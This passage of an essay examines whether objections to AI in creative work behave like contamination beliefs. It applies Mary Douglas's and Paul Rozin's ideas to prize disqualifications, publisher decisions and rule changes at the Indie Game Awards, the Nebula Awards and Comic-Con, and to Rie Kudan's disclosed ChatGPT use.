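The best-known account of pollution is the anthropologist Mary Douglas's *Purity and Danger* (1966), which defines dirt as matter out of place. Shoes aren't dirty in themselves, but it is dirty to put them on the dining table. In her view, a society's ideas about pollution protect the categories it uses to make sense of the world, so whatever crosses between them seems unclean. She also pointed out that pollution doesn't depend on intention, so a person who breaks a food taboo by accident is as polluted as one who breaks it on purpose.

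Douglas's idea fits the fact that the same AI picture bothers fewer people in a gallery of AI pictures than in a contest for human artists, where it is out of place. It also fits Sandfall's posters, which caused trouble even though nobody had intended to sell them.

A related belief is what anthropologists call the law of contagion, the idea that things "once in contact" are "always in contact". Early anthropologists described it in traditional cultures. In *Operation of the Laws of Sympathetic Magic in Disgust and Other Domains*, Rozin, Millman and Nemeroff (1986) showed that it also fits how Americans respond to disgusting, dangerous or treasured objects. (Newman and Bloom's contagion, the feeling that an original keeps something of its maker, is the pleasant form of the same belief.) According to *Contamination without contact*, people are reluctant to drink orange juice that a sterilised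 cockroach has briefly touched, or to wear a sweater that a Nazi has touched.

Even the briefest contact is enough to make people averse to an object, which psychologists call dose insensitivity. The aversion usually lasts, and sterilising, deodorising or even burning the object doesn't completely remove it. *Proximity effect in adults’ contamination intuitions* (2011) explains that people also behave as though an object that has picked up a bad property can pass it on to other objects.

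For example, many people refuse to drink treated sewage, even when it has been purified so thoroughly that engineers have to put minerals back for flavour. Carol Nemeroff, one of the psychologists behind the 1986 paper, told Live Science's *Would You Drink Recycled Sewage* that treatment removes the contaminants, but "What you can't do is unhook its original identity as sewage."

These findings suggest three tests for whether someone treats AI as a contaminant or objects to it in proportion to what it contributed to the work.

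| | If AI contaminates a work | If the objection is proportionate |
|---|---|---|
| Does the amount matter? | No, a trace is enough | Yes, a small use is a small fault |
| Does removal cure it? | No, the work stays tainted | Yes, or nearly |
| Does it spread by association? | Yes, to other works and people | No, only the AI part is at fault |

People can respond disproportionately for other reasons, such as convenience. A school that bans all nuts does so because a total ban is easier to run, not because it thinks every trace of nut is equally dangerous. One answer in the middle column is therefore weak evidence of contamination, and even all three don't prove that anybody feels disgust.

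### The tests applied to *Expedition 33*

The organisers' rule has no minimum, so it made no difference to them that the only AI material anyone has identified in the game was placeholder art on a few surfaces. Players seem to have cared more about the amount. The screenshots had been public since April, and most of those who saw them evidently didn't think a few odd posters spoiled the game. However, Comics Beat says the information wasn't widespread, so many players may not have heard about it.

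Replacing the posters didn't resolve the objection either, although Sandfall had done so nearly eight months before the awards. This is close to Nemeroff's point about sewage, because the posters were gone but the game's history had not changed. But it can be reasonable to care about how something was made. Someone who refuses a carpet because children wove it isn't being superstitious, and washing the carpet wouldn't change their mind. If the organisers wanted to reward studios that had worked without AI, replacing the posters didn't change whether Sandfall qualified.

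In the same announcement, the organisers withdrew another honour, which offers evidence on whether the taint spreads. They had named the developer of the game *Chantey* as one of their "Indie Vanguards". According to the A.V. Club, the game's only producer and distributor was ModRetro, which makes a handheld console. That week ModRetro had unveiled a special edition of the console named after Anduril, the weapons company of ModRetro's founder, Palmer Luckey, and advertised that it was made of the same metal as Anduril's attack drones. The organisers said this went "strictly against the values" of the show.

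AI played no part in that decision, but the decision resembles contagion. The objection to the drones extended to their maker, then to his console company, and then to a developer whose game the company sold. Again there is a more ordinary explanation, which is that ModRetro makes money from sales of *Chantey*, and an award would have helped to sell it. People who boycott a company usually also boycott its suppliers' products if the company profits from them, without believing that the products are contaminated.

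Larian's case is closer to contagion by AI. The studio said that nothing AI-generated would appear in its games and denied using AI to generate concept art, but many fans swore to boycott it anyway, according to Comics Beat. Their objection had moved from the contents of a game to the company. New York magazine, quoted in Slashdot's *Do Gamers Hate AI*, says that games developed without generative AI were also facing backlash. Players who objected to those games may just have been wrong about how they were made. Someone who wrongly believes that a model voiced a character is objecting to what they think is in the game, and might well drop the objection on learning that an actor did it.

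### Did the false declaration cost Sandfall the prizes?

A simpler explanation is that Sandfall was disqualified because its representative had told the organisers something untrue, and competitions often disqualify people for that. Mike Towndrow, who announced the decision in a video, began with the organisers' stance against AI but also said the studio had agreed that it had used none. If that false assurance was the real offence, hidden authorship explains the decision without the idea of contamination.

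But an honest declaration would not have made the game eligible. If the representative had written that the studio once made some temporary textures with AI and replaced them in the first week, the organisers would have excluded *Expedition 33* before the vote, because the rule treats disclosed and undisclosed AI alike. Because the declaration was false, they had to take the prizes back in public instead.

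The *Chantey* decision supports the same conclusion, since no one has reported that its developer declared anything false. The organisers were willing to withdraw an honour because of their values alone.

It isn't clear that anyone meant to deceive them, either. Meurisse had already talked to a national newspaper about using AI, which someone trying to hide it would be unlikely to do. The representative may not have known about an experiment from three years earlier, or may have been thinking of the game as it then stood. The A.V. Club concludes that Sandfall's statement is as good an account as anyone can get, because the public can rely only on developers' word and players' scrutiny.

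Some people had also complained that the game was too polished, and its team too large, for an independent competition. Those complaints may have made the withdrawal more welcome, but the organisers did not give them as a reason.

### Tor withdraws a cover

Tor, a publisher, faced a similar problem in November 2026, with contracts on both sides that banned AI. Ilona Andrews is the pen name of a married couple who write fantasy novels. When Tor revealed the cover of their book *This Crown Will Not Rule Me*, readers said that parts looked AI-generated. The couple asked Tor for proof that a person had made it. On 20 November, Tor announced that generative AI had been used in the cover without its knowledge or the couple's, and that no finished book would carry the design. *Generative AI on This Crown’s Cover* (Andrews, 2026) includes the statement.

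The authors' contract and Tor's contracts with artists all have a clause against AI. Neither Tor nor the authors named the artist, and the authors asked readers not to attack that person online. The artist has given no public account. The authors wrote that the art department had received a sketch that looked like any other cover sketch. Two artists, Markova and Zakuga Art, had raised the alarm in comments on Instagram.

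Tor evidently thought the cover looked good enough to reveal, so taste doesn't easily explain this case either. Tor did not say how much of the picture came from a model. It rejected the whole design, and nobody seems to have suggested having a painter redo the suspect parts, as Sandfall did with its posters. That looks like dose insensitivity, but Tor may have had practical reasons. When a publisher doubts an artist's word, finding out which parts of a single image a person painted could take longer than commissioning a new one.

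Removal worked much better here than it did for Sandfall. The authors thanked their readers, Tor promised a new cover, and the first commenters on the announcement were still looking forward to the novel. The AI was confined to the cover, and one of them wrote that at least there was none in the book's content.

The same blog post has a clearer example of spread. Earlier in 2026 the authors had signed a deal with a company that makes vertical dramas, short serials filmed for phone screens. They specified human actors and writers and no AI, and the company agreed. After announcing the deal, they realised how much generative AI the company used in its other productions. They were negotiating to end the contract, although nobody had proposed using AI in their own series. The authors blamed themselves for not doing their research and said the company had been gracious about it.

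A contamination theorist would call this contagion by association. The authors could also reasonably have worried that a company used to working with AI might add AI material without saying so, especially after what had just happened with the cover. Or they may not have wanted their name to promote a business they disapproved of.

Hidden authorship explains more of the Tor case than of Sandfall's. A cover painting is a complete work by one artist, and buyers and authors thought a person had painted it. The contracts also made the concealment a breach. But the clauses raise the same difficulty as the Indie Game Awards' rule. Readers and authors wanted a human-made cover, and disclosing the AI at the start would only have led Tor to refuse the cover sooner.

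### Objecting to any amount

Some people who reject even the smallest use of AI explain why, so we can check whether their reasons resemble contamination. In November 2026, 19 judges of the Independent Games Festival, another prize for independent games, said they would not vote for any game that used generative AI. *Some IGF Judges Are 'Declining To Vote'* (Plunkett, 2026) reproduces their statement. They made no exception for code, which they called a creative discipline that deserves the same respect as any other part of a game. They also asked award organisers to adopt a policy against AI, as *We feel responsible to push past defeatism* (Kerr, 2026) reports.

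The judges list harms to the environment, to artists' and developers' incomes, to the minds of AI users and to the reliability of information, and say these harms don't depend on what a model generates. They also object to training on people's past work without consent. None of these objections is about purity. But such harms normally grow with use, and making one texture in 2022 used very little electricity and probably took no commission from an artist, since the studio always intended to replace it. The judges need a further reason to refuse a game over one texture, and they give two: solidarity with people who despair over the future of their craft, and a wish to stop AI from becoming normal. They say they want to push back against what the industry calls inevitable.

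They are also more forgiving towards people than a belief in contagion would suggest. The statement expresses solidarity with developers who tried these tools and have since turned against them, and with those whose employers make them use AI. They think a person can regain good standing by giving up AI, but they offer no similar route for a game. Broche, who tried AI, disliked it and gave it up, is the kind of developer they welcome, though his game might not have got their votes.

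The 19 jurors who signed the statement don't speak for the festival. Plunkett reports that many other jurors had significant reservations about it, while some agreed with its concerns but feared that signing would hurt their careers. The festival lets each juror vote according to their own tastes and values.

J. Robert Lennon, who edits the literary magazine Epoch, goes further in *On AI, in EPOCH and Elsewhere*, arguing that writers have no legitimate use for AI, even for research or outlining. He reasons that people who ask a model to do these things did not do them, so they did not write and are not writers. This is about the strongest form of dose insensitivity possible, since even the smallest use disqualifies someone as a writer.

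The first step of Lennon's argument is sound, because a writer who has a model outline a book did not outline it. But they may still have written every sentence. Historical novelists have long used paid researchers, and nobody says that they didn't write their novels. To get from "you didn't do this part" to "you are not a writer", Lennon has to assume that the missing part spoils the rest, which is the idea of contamination.

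Lennon doesn't claim that AI work is always bad. He admits that models can produce a story that fools experts, and says he "wept, you might say, through my retching" at an AI-made nostalgia video. The video moved and disgusted him at the same time, which is hard to explain if his disgust is a judgment of its quality. He also expects more AI writing to get into his magazine, because he knows no reliable way to keep it out.

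### How creators feel about their own AI-assisted work

People who use AI sometimes describe themselves in similar terms. In *Contamination*, the blogger catnew (2026) writes that months of working with Claude left her afraid that she no longer had original ideas and was "contaminated with AI". She thinks nearly everything anyone makes from 2026 onwards will be stained too. She was still using the tools at work, and called them both thrilling and harrowing.

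*Made in the Image of the Creator* (Carson, Hanel and Van Tilburg, 2026) looked for such feelings in a larger group, through three experiments with 651 people in the United States and the United Kingdom. Each participant recalled one creative work they had made alone and one they had made with AI, in random order, and answered the same questions about both. Most chose writing or visual art. All of them used AI at least twice a week, so the sample left out people who avoid it.

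The researchers expected AI-assisted work to provoke what they call "existential ick", meaning disgust, guilt and shame. They measured guilt and shame in the first two experiments and disgust only in the second, which had 250 participants. The table gives the second experiment's average ratings on a scale from 1 to 7, where 1 meant "very slightly or not at all" for the three emotions.

| | Made alone | Made with AI |
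|---|---|---|
| Guilt | 1.41 | 1.84 |
| Disgust | 1.29 | 1.57 |
| Shame | 1.40 | 1.66 |
| Feeling authentic while making it | 6.21 | 4.97 |
| Feeling that the work contains love | 5.60 | 3.92 |

All three emotions were higher for the AI-assisted work, and the differences are very unlikely to be due to chance. But they were low in both columns, and the typical participant felt hardly any disgust. Guilt ratings also varied more for the AI-assisted work, which suggests that a minority felt quite guilty while most felt little or nothing. The first experiment found larger increases in guilt and shame, though negative emotions as a whole did not rise significantly.

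The loss of good feelings was much larger than the increase in bad ones. People felt less authentic, less proud and inspired, and less able to see themselves in what they had made. Carson and colleagues argue that love explains much of this. In a mediation analysis like the one Raj and colleagues used for readers, the feeling that the work contained less of the maker's love accounted for about 55% of the drop in authenticity. They tried to test this in the third experiment by getting some participants to dwell on the parts of their unaided work they felt passionate about, and others on the parts they didn't. This made no significant difference to love or authenticity, so the experiment gives no evidence that one causes the other.

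In the second experiment, participants said how central AI had been to the work, from little or no role to having made almost all of it. Those who had relied on it more felt less authentic, but the correlation was only −0.13, so the extent of AI's role accounted for less than 2% of the differences in how authentic people felt. Carson and colleagues conclude that any degree of AI use seems to reduce authenticity.

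This is weaker evidence of dose insensitivity than it sounds, because different people were describing different works. Someone who barely cared about a birthday poem, for instance, might have let AI write all of it without feeling inauthentic. A better test would randomly assign people to use AI for a tenth, half or all of the same task. The researchers say more work is needed to find out whether some level of AI use leaves authenticity intact.

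The design has a broader weakness, because participants chose which works to remember. Someone asked for a piece they made alone may think of a quilt that took all winter, while someone asked for a piece they made with AI may think of a flyer. In the second experiment, 59 of the unaided works were crafts, hobbies or home projects, compared with 25 of the AI-assisted ones. The gap in authenticity still remained when the researchers allowed for how much effort people thought each work had taken.

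Guilt and disgust also suggest different explanations, because disgust is the usual response to contamination, while people feel guilty when they think they have done something wrong. Guilt rose slightly more than disgust here, and it could have come from secrecy. Carson and colleagues cite earlier research in which people felt guiltier about letting AI write an emotional message because passing it off as their own seemed dishonest. A participant who had told everyone about the AI might have felt no guilt. But weak disgust doesn't rule out contagion. The experiments in *Contamination without contact* found that when a taint comes from someone's intentions rather than physical touch, people's aversion to it is less closely tied to disgust. Nobody can touch an AI model, so any contamination from AI would probably be of this kind.

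### The case for a strict rule

A total ban can make sense even to people who don't believe in contamination, because organisers only have to decide whether a studio used any AI. If a prize allowed a little, they would have to say how much and how to measure it. Five per cent of a game could mean five per cent of its pictures, its code, its running time or the hours people worked on it, and every studio near the limit would argue for the measure that suited it. The Nebula Awards, for science fiction and fantasy, have also moved from a disclosure rule to a ban.

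The other argument is that small uses of AI lead to larger ones. Tim Bender runs Hooded Horse, which publishes the strategy game *Manor Lords*, and his contracts with developers forbid AI assets. In PC Gamer's *We will f\*ck up*, he says he advises developers not to use AI even for placeholders, because of what happened to Sandfall. He calls AI art "cancerous" because it spreads. A studio can refuse to use AI art and still receive some from a freelancer or an outsourcing company.

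In the comments under Techdirt's *Game Publisher Bans Working With Devs That Use Any AI* (2026), a reader who says they have worked as a game developer points out that temporary material often ends up in finished games. Another commenter recalls that developers used to make their placeholders bright pink so that nobody would overlook them. An AI-generated poster looks finished, so a tester has no reason to flag it. Either a ban on AI placeholders or the use of bright pink ones would have prevented Sandfall's mistake.

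Bender often uses the language of infection and seems to believe in contamination, but his policy is milder than the Indie Game Awards' because it treats the problem as fixable. He expects some AI art to get into his company's games despite the ban, and says the company will remove and replace it when that happens, as Sandfall did.

### The case against it

Windows Central's *The Indie Game Awards disqualifies Expedition 33 for AI usage* argues that the line on AI use is less clear than it looks. For years, artists have used Photoshop features that rely on some form of AI to fill gaps in a picture automatically or enlarge it. Even if the rule covers only generative AI, some of Photoshop's newer tools are generative, and an artist may not know which ones.

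People who favour strict rules also disagree about which uses of AI to ban. Hooded Horse's contracts ban AI "assets", which to developers normally means pictures, sound and text but not code. The 19 festival judges say code is no exception, and Lennon's rule covers research. Each rule gives a yes or no answer, but a game with hand-painted art and some AI-written code would satisfy Hooded Horse's rule and break the judges' rule.

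A clear rule is also of limited use if nobody can tell who has broken it. The Indie Game Awards had to rely on what studios told them, and they found out about the AI use in *Expedition 33* because players had saved screenshots and a producer had spoken openly to a newspaper. A studio that used far more AI but kept its files private and gave no interviews could have kept its prizes. Windows Central warns that strict rules may therefore encourage studios to stay silent about using AI, and could leave few games eligible as these tools become a normal part of development.

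Techdirt's writer thinks that Bender has confused keeping AI art out of finished games with keeping it out of development, and that he could check the finished games more carefully while leaving developers free to experiment. Several commenters pointed out that checking is harder than this suggests, because a large game contains thousands of pictures and missing one poster would leave AI art in the finished game. The writer also overlooks Bender's statement that he sees AI art as a matter of ethics, since someone who thinks the tool is wrong has no reason to allow it in the early stages.

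The strongest practical objection to the Indie Game Awards' rule is that it penalizes careful studios for disclosing a mistake. A studio that finds a stray AI texture in the week after release can replace it under Bender's policy and say so, with little harm to itself. Under the awards' rule, replacing the texture doesn't help, and announcing it gives up any chance of a prize. The studio is therefore safer writing a patch note that calls the picture a "placeholder texture" and doesn't mention AI.

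## The Nebula Awards: a disclosure rule replaced by a ban

On 19 December 2025, the day after *Expedition 33* won its two prizes, the Science Fiction and Fantasy Writers Association (SFWA) announced a more lenient AI rule for its Nebula Awards. The rule, which lasted a few hours, allowed writers who had used AI for part of a work to compete if they disclosed it.

### Two rules in one day

SFWA's members are professional writers, who nominate works for the Nebulas and vote for the winners. In *On the Nebula Awards Rules for Our Current Nominations Cycle* (2025), SFWA's president, Kate Ristau, announced that works written wholly by a language model were ineligible. Writers who had used a model in any other way had to disclose this when they accepted a nomination. Voters would see on the final ballot what the writers had used it for, and could then decide. Anthony Eichenlaub, the vice-president,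 used the phrase "Trust the voters" to sum up much of the thinking behind that year's rule changes.

Authors and fans condemned SFWA for not banning AI completely, according to Gizmodo's *Nebula Awards yelled at until they completely ban use of AI*. The board voted again that day. Ristau (2025) announced in *AMENDED RULES for the Nebula Awards* that works written "either wholly or partially" by a language model were now ineligible. Writers still had to disclose any use of a model during the writing process, but SFWA would now disqualify them for it. On 22 December SFWA apologised for the "distress and distrust" it had caused and invited people to answer a survey about AI.

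This is a fairly direct test of whether disclosure satisfies critics. The first rule allowed AI use only if writers declared it, and nobody was arguing about a particular story, so the critics can't have been reacting to a deception or to bad prose. Writers would, however, have declared their AI use only after being nominated, so a member could have nominated a story while mistakenly believing that a person had written all of it. But someone who objected only to that could have asked SFWA to collect the declarations earlier.

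### What the rules mean for four writers

In February 2026, SFWA's *Advocacy Corner* (2026) gave examples of acceptable and disqualifying uses of AI. The table applies both December rules, read literally, and this later guidance to four imaginary writers.

| How the writer uses AI | First rule | Ban, later that day | February guidance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drafts with a language model | Ineligible if the model wrote everything, otherwise eligible with disclosure | Ineligible | Ineligible |
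| Brainstorms with one | Eligible with disclosure | Ineligible, if brainstorming is part of "the writing process" | Not mentioned |
| Corrects grammar with one | Eligible with disclosure | Ineligible | Depends on the tool |
| Uses a search engine with built-in AI | Eligible, but may have to disclose it | Possibly ineligible | Database searches are acceptable, but AI summaries are not mentioned |

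The ban clearly affects writers who draft with a model. Whether it affects those who brainstorm with one depends on when writing begins. SFWA's survey includes an answer that treats brainstorming and research as separate from "the writing itself", but that answer is an opinion respondents could choose, not an interpretation of the rule.

The guidance allows spellcheck and "rules-based editing tools", but disqualifies anyone who has a model change the tone of a passage or rewrite it for consistency. Writers can therefore use a traditional grammar checker, which might flag a plural subject with a singular verb, but probably not a program that uses a language model to reword the sentence. Many writers won't know which kind they have.

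A writer who uses a search engine may not have chosen to use AI. A reader commenting on the new rules asked whether SFWA would disqualify nominees for using Google, which puts AI summaries above its search results. SFWA still hasn't answered that directly in its guidance.

### Jason Sanford's objections

Jason Sanford, who reports on the science fiction community, attacked the first rule in *SFWA changes Nebula Award rules to allow partial LLM usage* (2025), minutes before SFWA withdrew it. He mainly objected that places on the ballot are limited, so a partly AI-generated story, even if it is labelled, can take a place from one that a person wrote unaided. This is closest to the livelihood objection, although the human writer loses an honour and not necessarily any income.

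Sanford also thought that a labelled AI story would legitimise the use of language models by becoming a finalist, even if nobody voted for it. This resembles a worry about contamination, since the harm doesn't depend on how much the model wrote. A more ordinary explanation is that a Nebula nomination is a mark of professional approval, and Sanford didn't want his profession to approve of writing with language models.

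His complaint closest to the deception objection was about a loophole that would let a writer generate an entire story with a model, change a few words and enter it as partly human. But the writer would still have had to disclose the AI use, so honesty wasn't the main problem. SFWA could have closed the loophole by limiting how much a model could write, without disqualifying anyone for using a grammar checker.

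Sanford doubted that any AI story would reach the ballot, because the programs "aren't that good at true creation". If he was right, voters would have kept AI stories out without a ban, so taste does not explain why he wanted one. His column doesn't cover consent, but SFWA's survey does. One of its answers is that writers cannot use the technology ethically, because its developers relied on piracy or because it harms the environment and marginalised people.

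### The charge of moral panic

In *Moral panic over AI at the Nebula Awards*, Josh Bernoff, who has surveyed writers about AI, calls SFWA's original disclosure rule "pretty reasonable" and a ban on all use of language models "completely impractical". He says it is wrong to generate creative prose and then seek an award for it, but he objects to disqualifying people for other uses of AI.

He imagines a writer who asks ChatGPT whether anyone has already used her theme, to avoid repeating their work by accident. Another asks Claude to point out her mannerisms, then decides which to cut. A third uses no AI herself but accepts suggestions from an editor who does. She could break the rule without knowing it, much as Mia Ballard says an acquaintance put AI wording into *Shy Girl* without telling her.

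A moral panic usually means alarm out of proportion to the threat. The term fits a rule that might disqualify a novelist over a search result, but it doesn't address the critics' reasons. A writer who thinks developers stole her books to train a model can calmly refuse to use it, even to find mannerisms. One commenter on Bernoff's post pointed out that most of his examples don't require AI. A librarian could help with the theme, and an ordinary text search could find the repeated phrases.

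The writer Erin Underwood argued in an open letter, much as Bernoff did, that some uses of AI should decide eligibility and others should not affect it. The novelist Chuck Wendig replied in *my open letter to that open letter about ai* (2025) that such reasonable requests are usually a "Trojan horse" for more exceptions. He may be right about some of the people making them. But SFWA's own guidance exempts spellcheck, so the argument is over where to draw the line, which his warning doesn't help decide.

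Like the Indie Game Awards' rule, the ban gives people a reason to hide their use of AI. Friedman (2025), a publishing reporter, calls policies like this "punitive transparency" because they ask writers to disclose AI use and then punish them for it. She quotes Kevin McLaughlin, president of the authors' group NINC, who considers the rule "purely performative" because nobody can establish whether a writer drafted with AI. SFWA admits in its guidance that it cannot determine this perfectly and says it supports authors' good-faith statements.

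The first rule also depended on honesty, but writers had less to lose by telling the truth. A writer who had asked a model for help with a title could have said so and hoped the voters didn't care. Sanford also warned that strict enforcement could lead to a "witch hunt" in which people search every story for traces of AI. Five months later, readers were searching Jamir Nazir's prize story in much the same way.

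### Comic-Con and Bandcamp

San Diego Comic-Con made the same change to its art show in January 2026. The earlier rules (Comic-Con, 2025) allowed AI pictures if exhibitors labelled them and didn't sell them. Exhibitors who had asked a model to imitate a particular artist also had to name that artist. Bleeding Cool's *After Two Years Of No-One Noticing, SDCC Changes Its A.I. Art Policy* suggests that the policy had gone unnoticed. 404 Media's *Comic-Con Bans AI Art After Artist Pushback* reports that Comic-Con banned anything made "partially or wholly" with AI about a day after artists noticed.

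The old rule had already dealt with deception by requiring labels, and with direct competition for buyers at the show by banning sales. Artists still objected. Karla Ortiz, who had called for a boycott over Coca-Cola's advertisements, complained that Comic-Con was giving "valuable space" to slop next to the work of actual artists. Her complaint resembles Sanford's about the ballot, because space at the show was limited.

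Ortiz also raised consent and livelihood. Comics Beat quotes her as saying that AI pictures exist only because of "stolen work" and then displace the people who made it. She told 404 Media that studios now generate early designs and storyboards with AI and hire artists just to paint the result, which shortens projects that used to support them. Tiana Oreglia, one of the first to notice the policy, also objected on grounds of taste, calling AI art "vapid facsimiles". Another artist, Tyler Crook, said he would never submit work to a show that displayed AI images beside his own. He may have felt that the AI images would contaminate his work, or he may simply have been threatening to withdraw to get the rule changed.

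Oreglia says Glen Wooten, an art show organiser, told her that the ban on sales was meant to discourage AI entries. The artists had instead thought such entries were welcome. A disclosure rule is easily misunderstood in this way because it has to permit whatever it requires people to disclose.

On 13 January, Bandcamp, an online store where musicians sell directly to fans, adopted a looser ban that covers music generated "wholly or in substantial part" by AI. Ars Technica's *Bandcamp bans purely AI-generated music from its platform* (2026) mentions cleaning up audio and suggesting chords as examples of minor assistance, and a song made with such help would probably be acceptable. Under the Nebula ban, a writer who got comparable help from a language model could be disqualified.

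Bandcamp is stricter about imitation. According to CMS's *AI-Generated Music* (2026), a law firm's note, musicians may not use AI at all to impersonate other artists or styles. Ghostwriter's "Heart on My Sleeve", which imitates Drake and The Weeknd, would break that rule no matter how much of the track he made himself.

*Bandcamp bans AI-generated music* (Townsend, 2026) reports that the company wants fans to be confident that people created the music they find there. This is one of Bandcamp's stated aims, and it comes close to the hidden-authorship explanation. Honest labels could also give fans that confidence, and the record industry announced labels for individual tracks six months later. A ban doesn't stop dishonest sellers, so Bandcamp asks users to report suspicious music and, according to Blunt, reserves the right to remove tracks "on suspicion". A musician could therefore lose a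 track without proof that AI made it.

### The Society of Authors' charter

In October 2026 the Society of Authors, a British trade union, used its *Charter of Ethical AI Use in the Creative Industries* (2026) to ask publishers, agents and prize bodies to publish their AI policies and assess the risks of each use. Signatories would also get permission before training a model on anyone's work and disclose when AI-generated material formed a significant part of a publication. Writers' organisations in Australia, New Zealand and Canada signed it. Its supporters include the novelists Kazuo Ishiguro and Tracy Chevalier, according to Albanese (2026) in *Authors, Industry Groups Announce Global ‘Charter’*.

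Many of the society's members were furious. Anna Ganley, the chief executive, apologised the next day for failing to explain the charter's purpose (Ganley, 2026, *CEO Blog*). She wrote that generative AI could never be truly ethical, partly because developers had trained it on authors' work without permission or payment. But she said people in publishing were already using it "in the shadows", and she wanted companies to say whether, how and where they used it.

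KJ Charles, a novelist and member of the society, shares Ganley's view of the ethics but calls the charter "jawdroppingly naive" in *Ethical GenAI and the Society of Authors*. She says that publishers who use AI to cut staff already know they are putting people out of work, and that with no inspections or penalties, they could advertise the society's approval and carry on. She also objects that the charter's existence implies ethical use is possible, and that the organisations apparently signed it without consulting their members.

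Only some of this counts against disclosure. Someone who strongly wants publishers to disclose their AI use might still reject a charter that nobody would enforce. But inspections wouldn't answer Charles's complaint that the charter treats some AI use as ethical. The Society of Authors seems to have recognised that the word "ethical" was part of the problem, because its *AI Charter feedback form* (2026) gave removing it from the title as an example of a possible change.

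The society withdrew on 21 October, a week after the launch. In the announcement, Alice Davis (2026) said the withdrawal would allow time to listen to members, who would discuss the next steps at their annual meeting in November. The Bookseller's *Society of Authors withdraws from Ethical AI Charter after member backlash* (2026) also attributes the decision to the members' reaction.

### Do professional bodies speak for audiences?

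These organisations represent people whose work competes with AI. The Society of Authors has 12,500 members, and Writer Beware's *Artificial Intelligence and Copyright* reproduces a letter in which SFWA says it has more than 2,500 commercially published writers as members. The Market Design blog post *Which trade organization is protecting its members from a real threat* (2025) presents the Nebula ban as a trade body protecting its members. Protecting members is a proper job for a trade body, but those members are not typical readers.

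Readers seem less hostile. Pew's respondents were about evenly split on whether learning of the AI would lower their opinion of a painting, and in Li and colleagues' experiment, mainly the confident writers marked AI-assisted stories down. A label would be enough for the readers in YouGov's survey who only wanted to know about AI use before starting a book. But none of these studies measured whether people want prizes to exclude AI work, and someone happy to read a labelled AI novel might still want the Nebula to go to a person.

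The loudest professionals may not speak for all their colleagues either. Bernoff says his survey found that fiction writers were even more polarised than writers of practical non-fiction, and that those who don't use AI were almost unanimously outraged by writing made with it. Writers who do use it have good reason to keep quiet when a colleague proposes a ban. SFWA's survey can't show how many writers use AI, because anyone could answer it, including non-members. It had 1,930 responses by 9 February 2026, and SFWA says its scientific accuracy matters less than the information it provides.

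The first Nebula rule might have shown more clearly what members thought. If a story with declared AI use had reached the ballot, members, including those who had said nothing in December, would have had to decide whether to vote for it.

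## Declared AI use in admired work: Rie Kudan, Vauhini Vara and the Christie's sale

SFWA's members never got to vote on a story whose author had declared using AI. A Japanese jury came closer in January 2024, when Rie Kudan, the novelist it had just chosen, told reporters that she had used ChatGPT, and the judges had to say whether they objected. Good work with disclosed AI use is the only case in the grid where both main explanations predict acceptance, so any objection to it must have another cause.

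### Rie Kudan's five per cent

Rie Kudan (spelled Qudan by English-language publishers) won the Akutagawa Prize, Japan's most prestigious award for up-and-coming writers, for *Sympathy Tower Tokyo*. Its main character, Sara Machina, is an architect designing a comfortable high-rise prison in a Japan she finds too tolerant of criminals. She questions a chatbot called AI-built, and its answers appear in the text.

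At the press conference after the award, Kudan said that about 5% of the book came directly from generative AI, according to South China Morning Post's *Japan author sparks debate after revealing she used AI in book*. News outlets around the world repeated the figure. AI Business' *Author Admits to Using AI to Write Award-winning Novel* reports her first clarification, that the borrowed text was all in the replies of AI-built, the novel's chatbot, and that she had modified it. In October 2024 she told Horimizu (2024), in *わたしの「ＡＩ観」* ("My View of AI"), that only one sentence, at the start of a long answer from the chatbot, was ChatGPT's word for word. She said the 5% was her rough estimate of how much she had used ChatGPT while making the book, for instance to ask how readers might react to a certain kind of character, or to sort out her thoughts before meeting her editor. She told Itakura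 (2025), in *Qudan Rie*, that she had come up with the number on the spot.

The later account is more convenient for Kudan than the first, and it rests on her word. But it is also more precise, and she had little reason to exaggerate her use of AI. Asked whether she was courting outrage, she says she simply answered without thinking. People still repeat the larger figure, and the Japan Times (2025) reported that she had taken the chatbot's half of the dialogue straight from ChatGPT.

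Counting sentences probably understates what the model contributed to Kudan's novel. She told the broadcaster NHK that the book "really started with chatGPT". She had asked ChatGPT what an updated, modern prison might be called, and it instantly listed names such as "Recovery Center" and "Second Chance Center", written in the Japanese script for foreign loanwords. She found the list glib, but it sounded like the way people around her talked, and that way of talking became the subject of the novel.

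The judges stood by their choice. Committee members had called the novel "practically flawless", according to a CNN report republished by MyJoyOnline. Committee member Keiichiro Hirano wrote on X that people had misunderstood Kudan's use of AI and that the committee did not see it as a problem in this book, though he expected this kind of use to cause problems in future. Another judge, Shuichi Yoshida, said AI had hardly come up in their discussions and that the panel may have seen it as "just another character in the story".

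Hirano was defending his own decision, so his statement is not quite a fresh judgement. Kudan also disclosed her use of AI only after she had won. But readers already knew that the lines belonged to a chatbot in the story, and were wrong only in assuming that a person had written them all. Anyone who admired AI-built's smooth, empty manner had credited Kudan with imitating a chatbot, when a real chatbot had written a little of the dialogue.

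Some people said on social media that they now wanted to read the book, while others called Kudan's use of ChatGPT "disrespectful" to authors who write without it. That complaint is about fairness between writers, and neither her candour nor her talent resolves it. Some Japanese prize organisers began to review their entry rules. The Nebula Awards later banned work written even partially by a language model, a rule under which a single generated sentence would have made her ineligible.

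Thorbecke (2025), in *The novel that turned ChatGPT panic into art*, thinks the outrage was out of proportion, partly because the novel is so critical of chatbots. Machina complains that the chatbot AI-built likes to "mansplain" things she never asked about, and thinks it has become so used to stealing other people's words that it feels no shame. The consent objection therefore appears in the novel itself, in a scene where the chatbot's replies draw on ChatGPT. Kudan told Horimizu that she is less critical of AI than her character is.

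The row did not hurt Kudan's career. By July 2025 publishers had released translations in South Korea, Taiwan, France, Italy and Germany, and she at first suspected that the book was selling abroad partly because "AI" was a fashionable word. Thélyson Orélien, by contrast, lost publishers in Canada and Germany over alleged undisclosed AI use, which he denies. Kudan's openness may explain some of the difference, but she also spoke two years earlier, before cancelled novels had made publishers wary, and said AI had produced only a small amount of her text.

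The advertising magazine *Kōkoku* then proposed a story in which Kudan would write 5% and a model 95%, and she accepted because interviewers kept asking about the percentage. The magazine published the story, "Shadow Rain", with the prompts and the long exchange behind it. She concluded that "The AI didn't come up with any ideas far beyond human intelligence." In June 2026 her publisher launched a subscription service with a dialogue between Kudan and the AI researcher Satoshi Kurahara on why people treat AI creation as taboo, according to Washinmura's *【New Subscription 'Shincho QUE'】Why Is AI-Generated Creation Taboo?* (2026).

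### "Ghosts": whose words are whose

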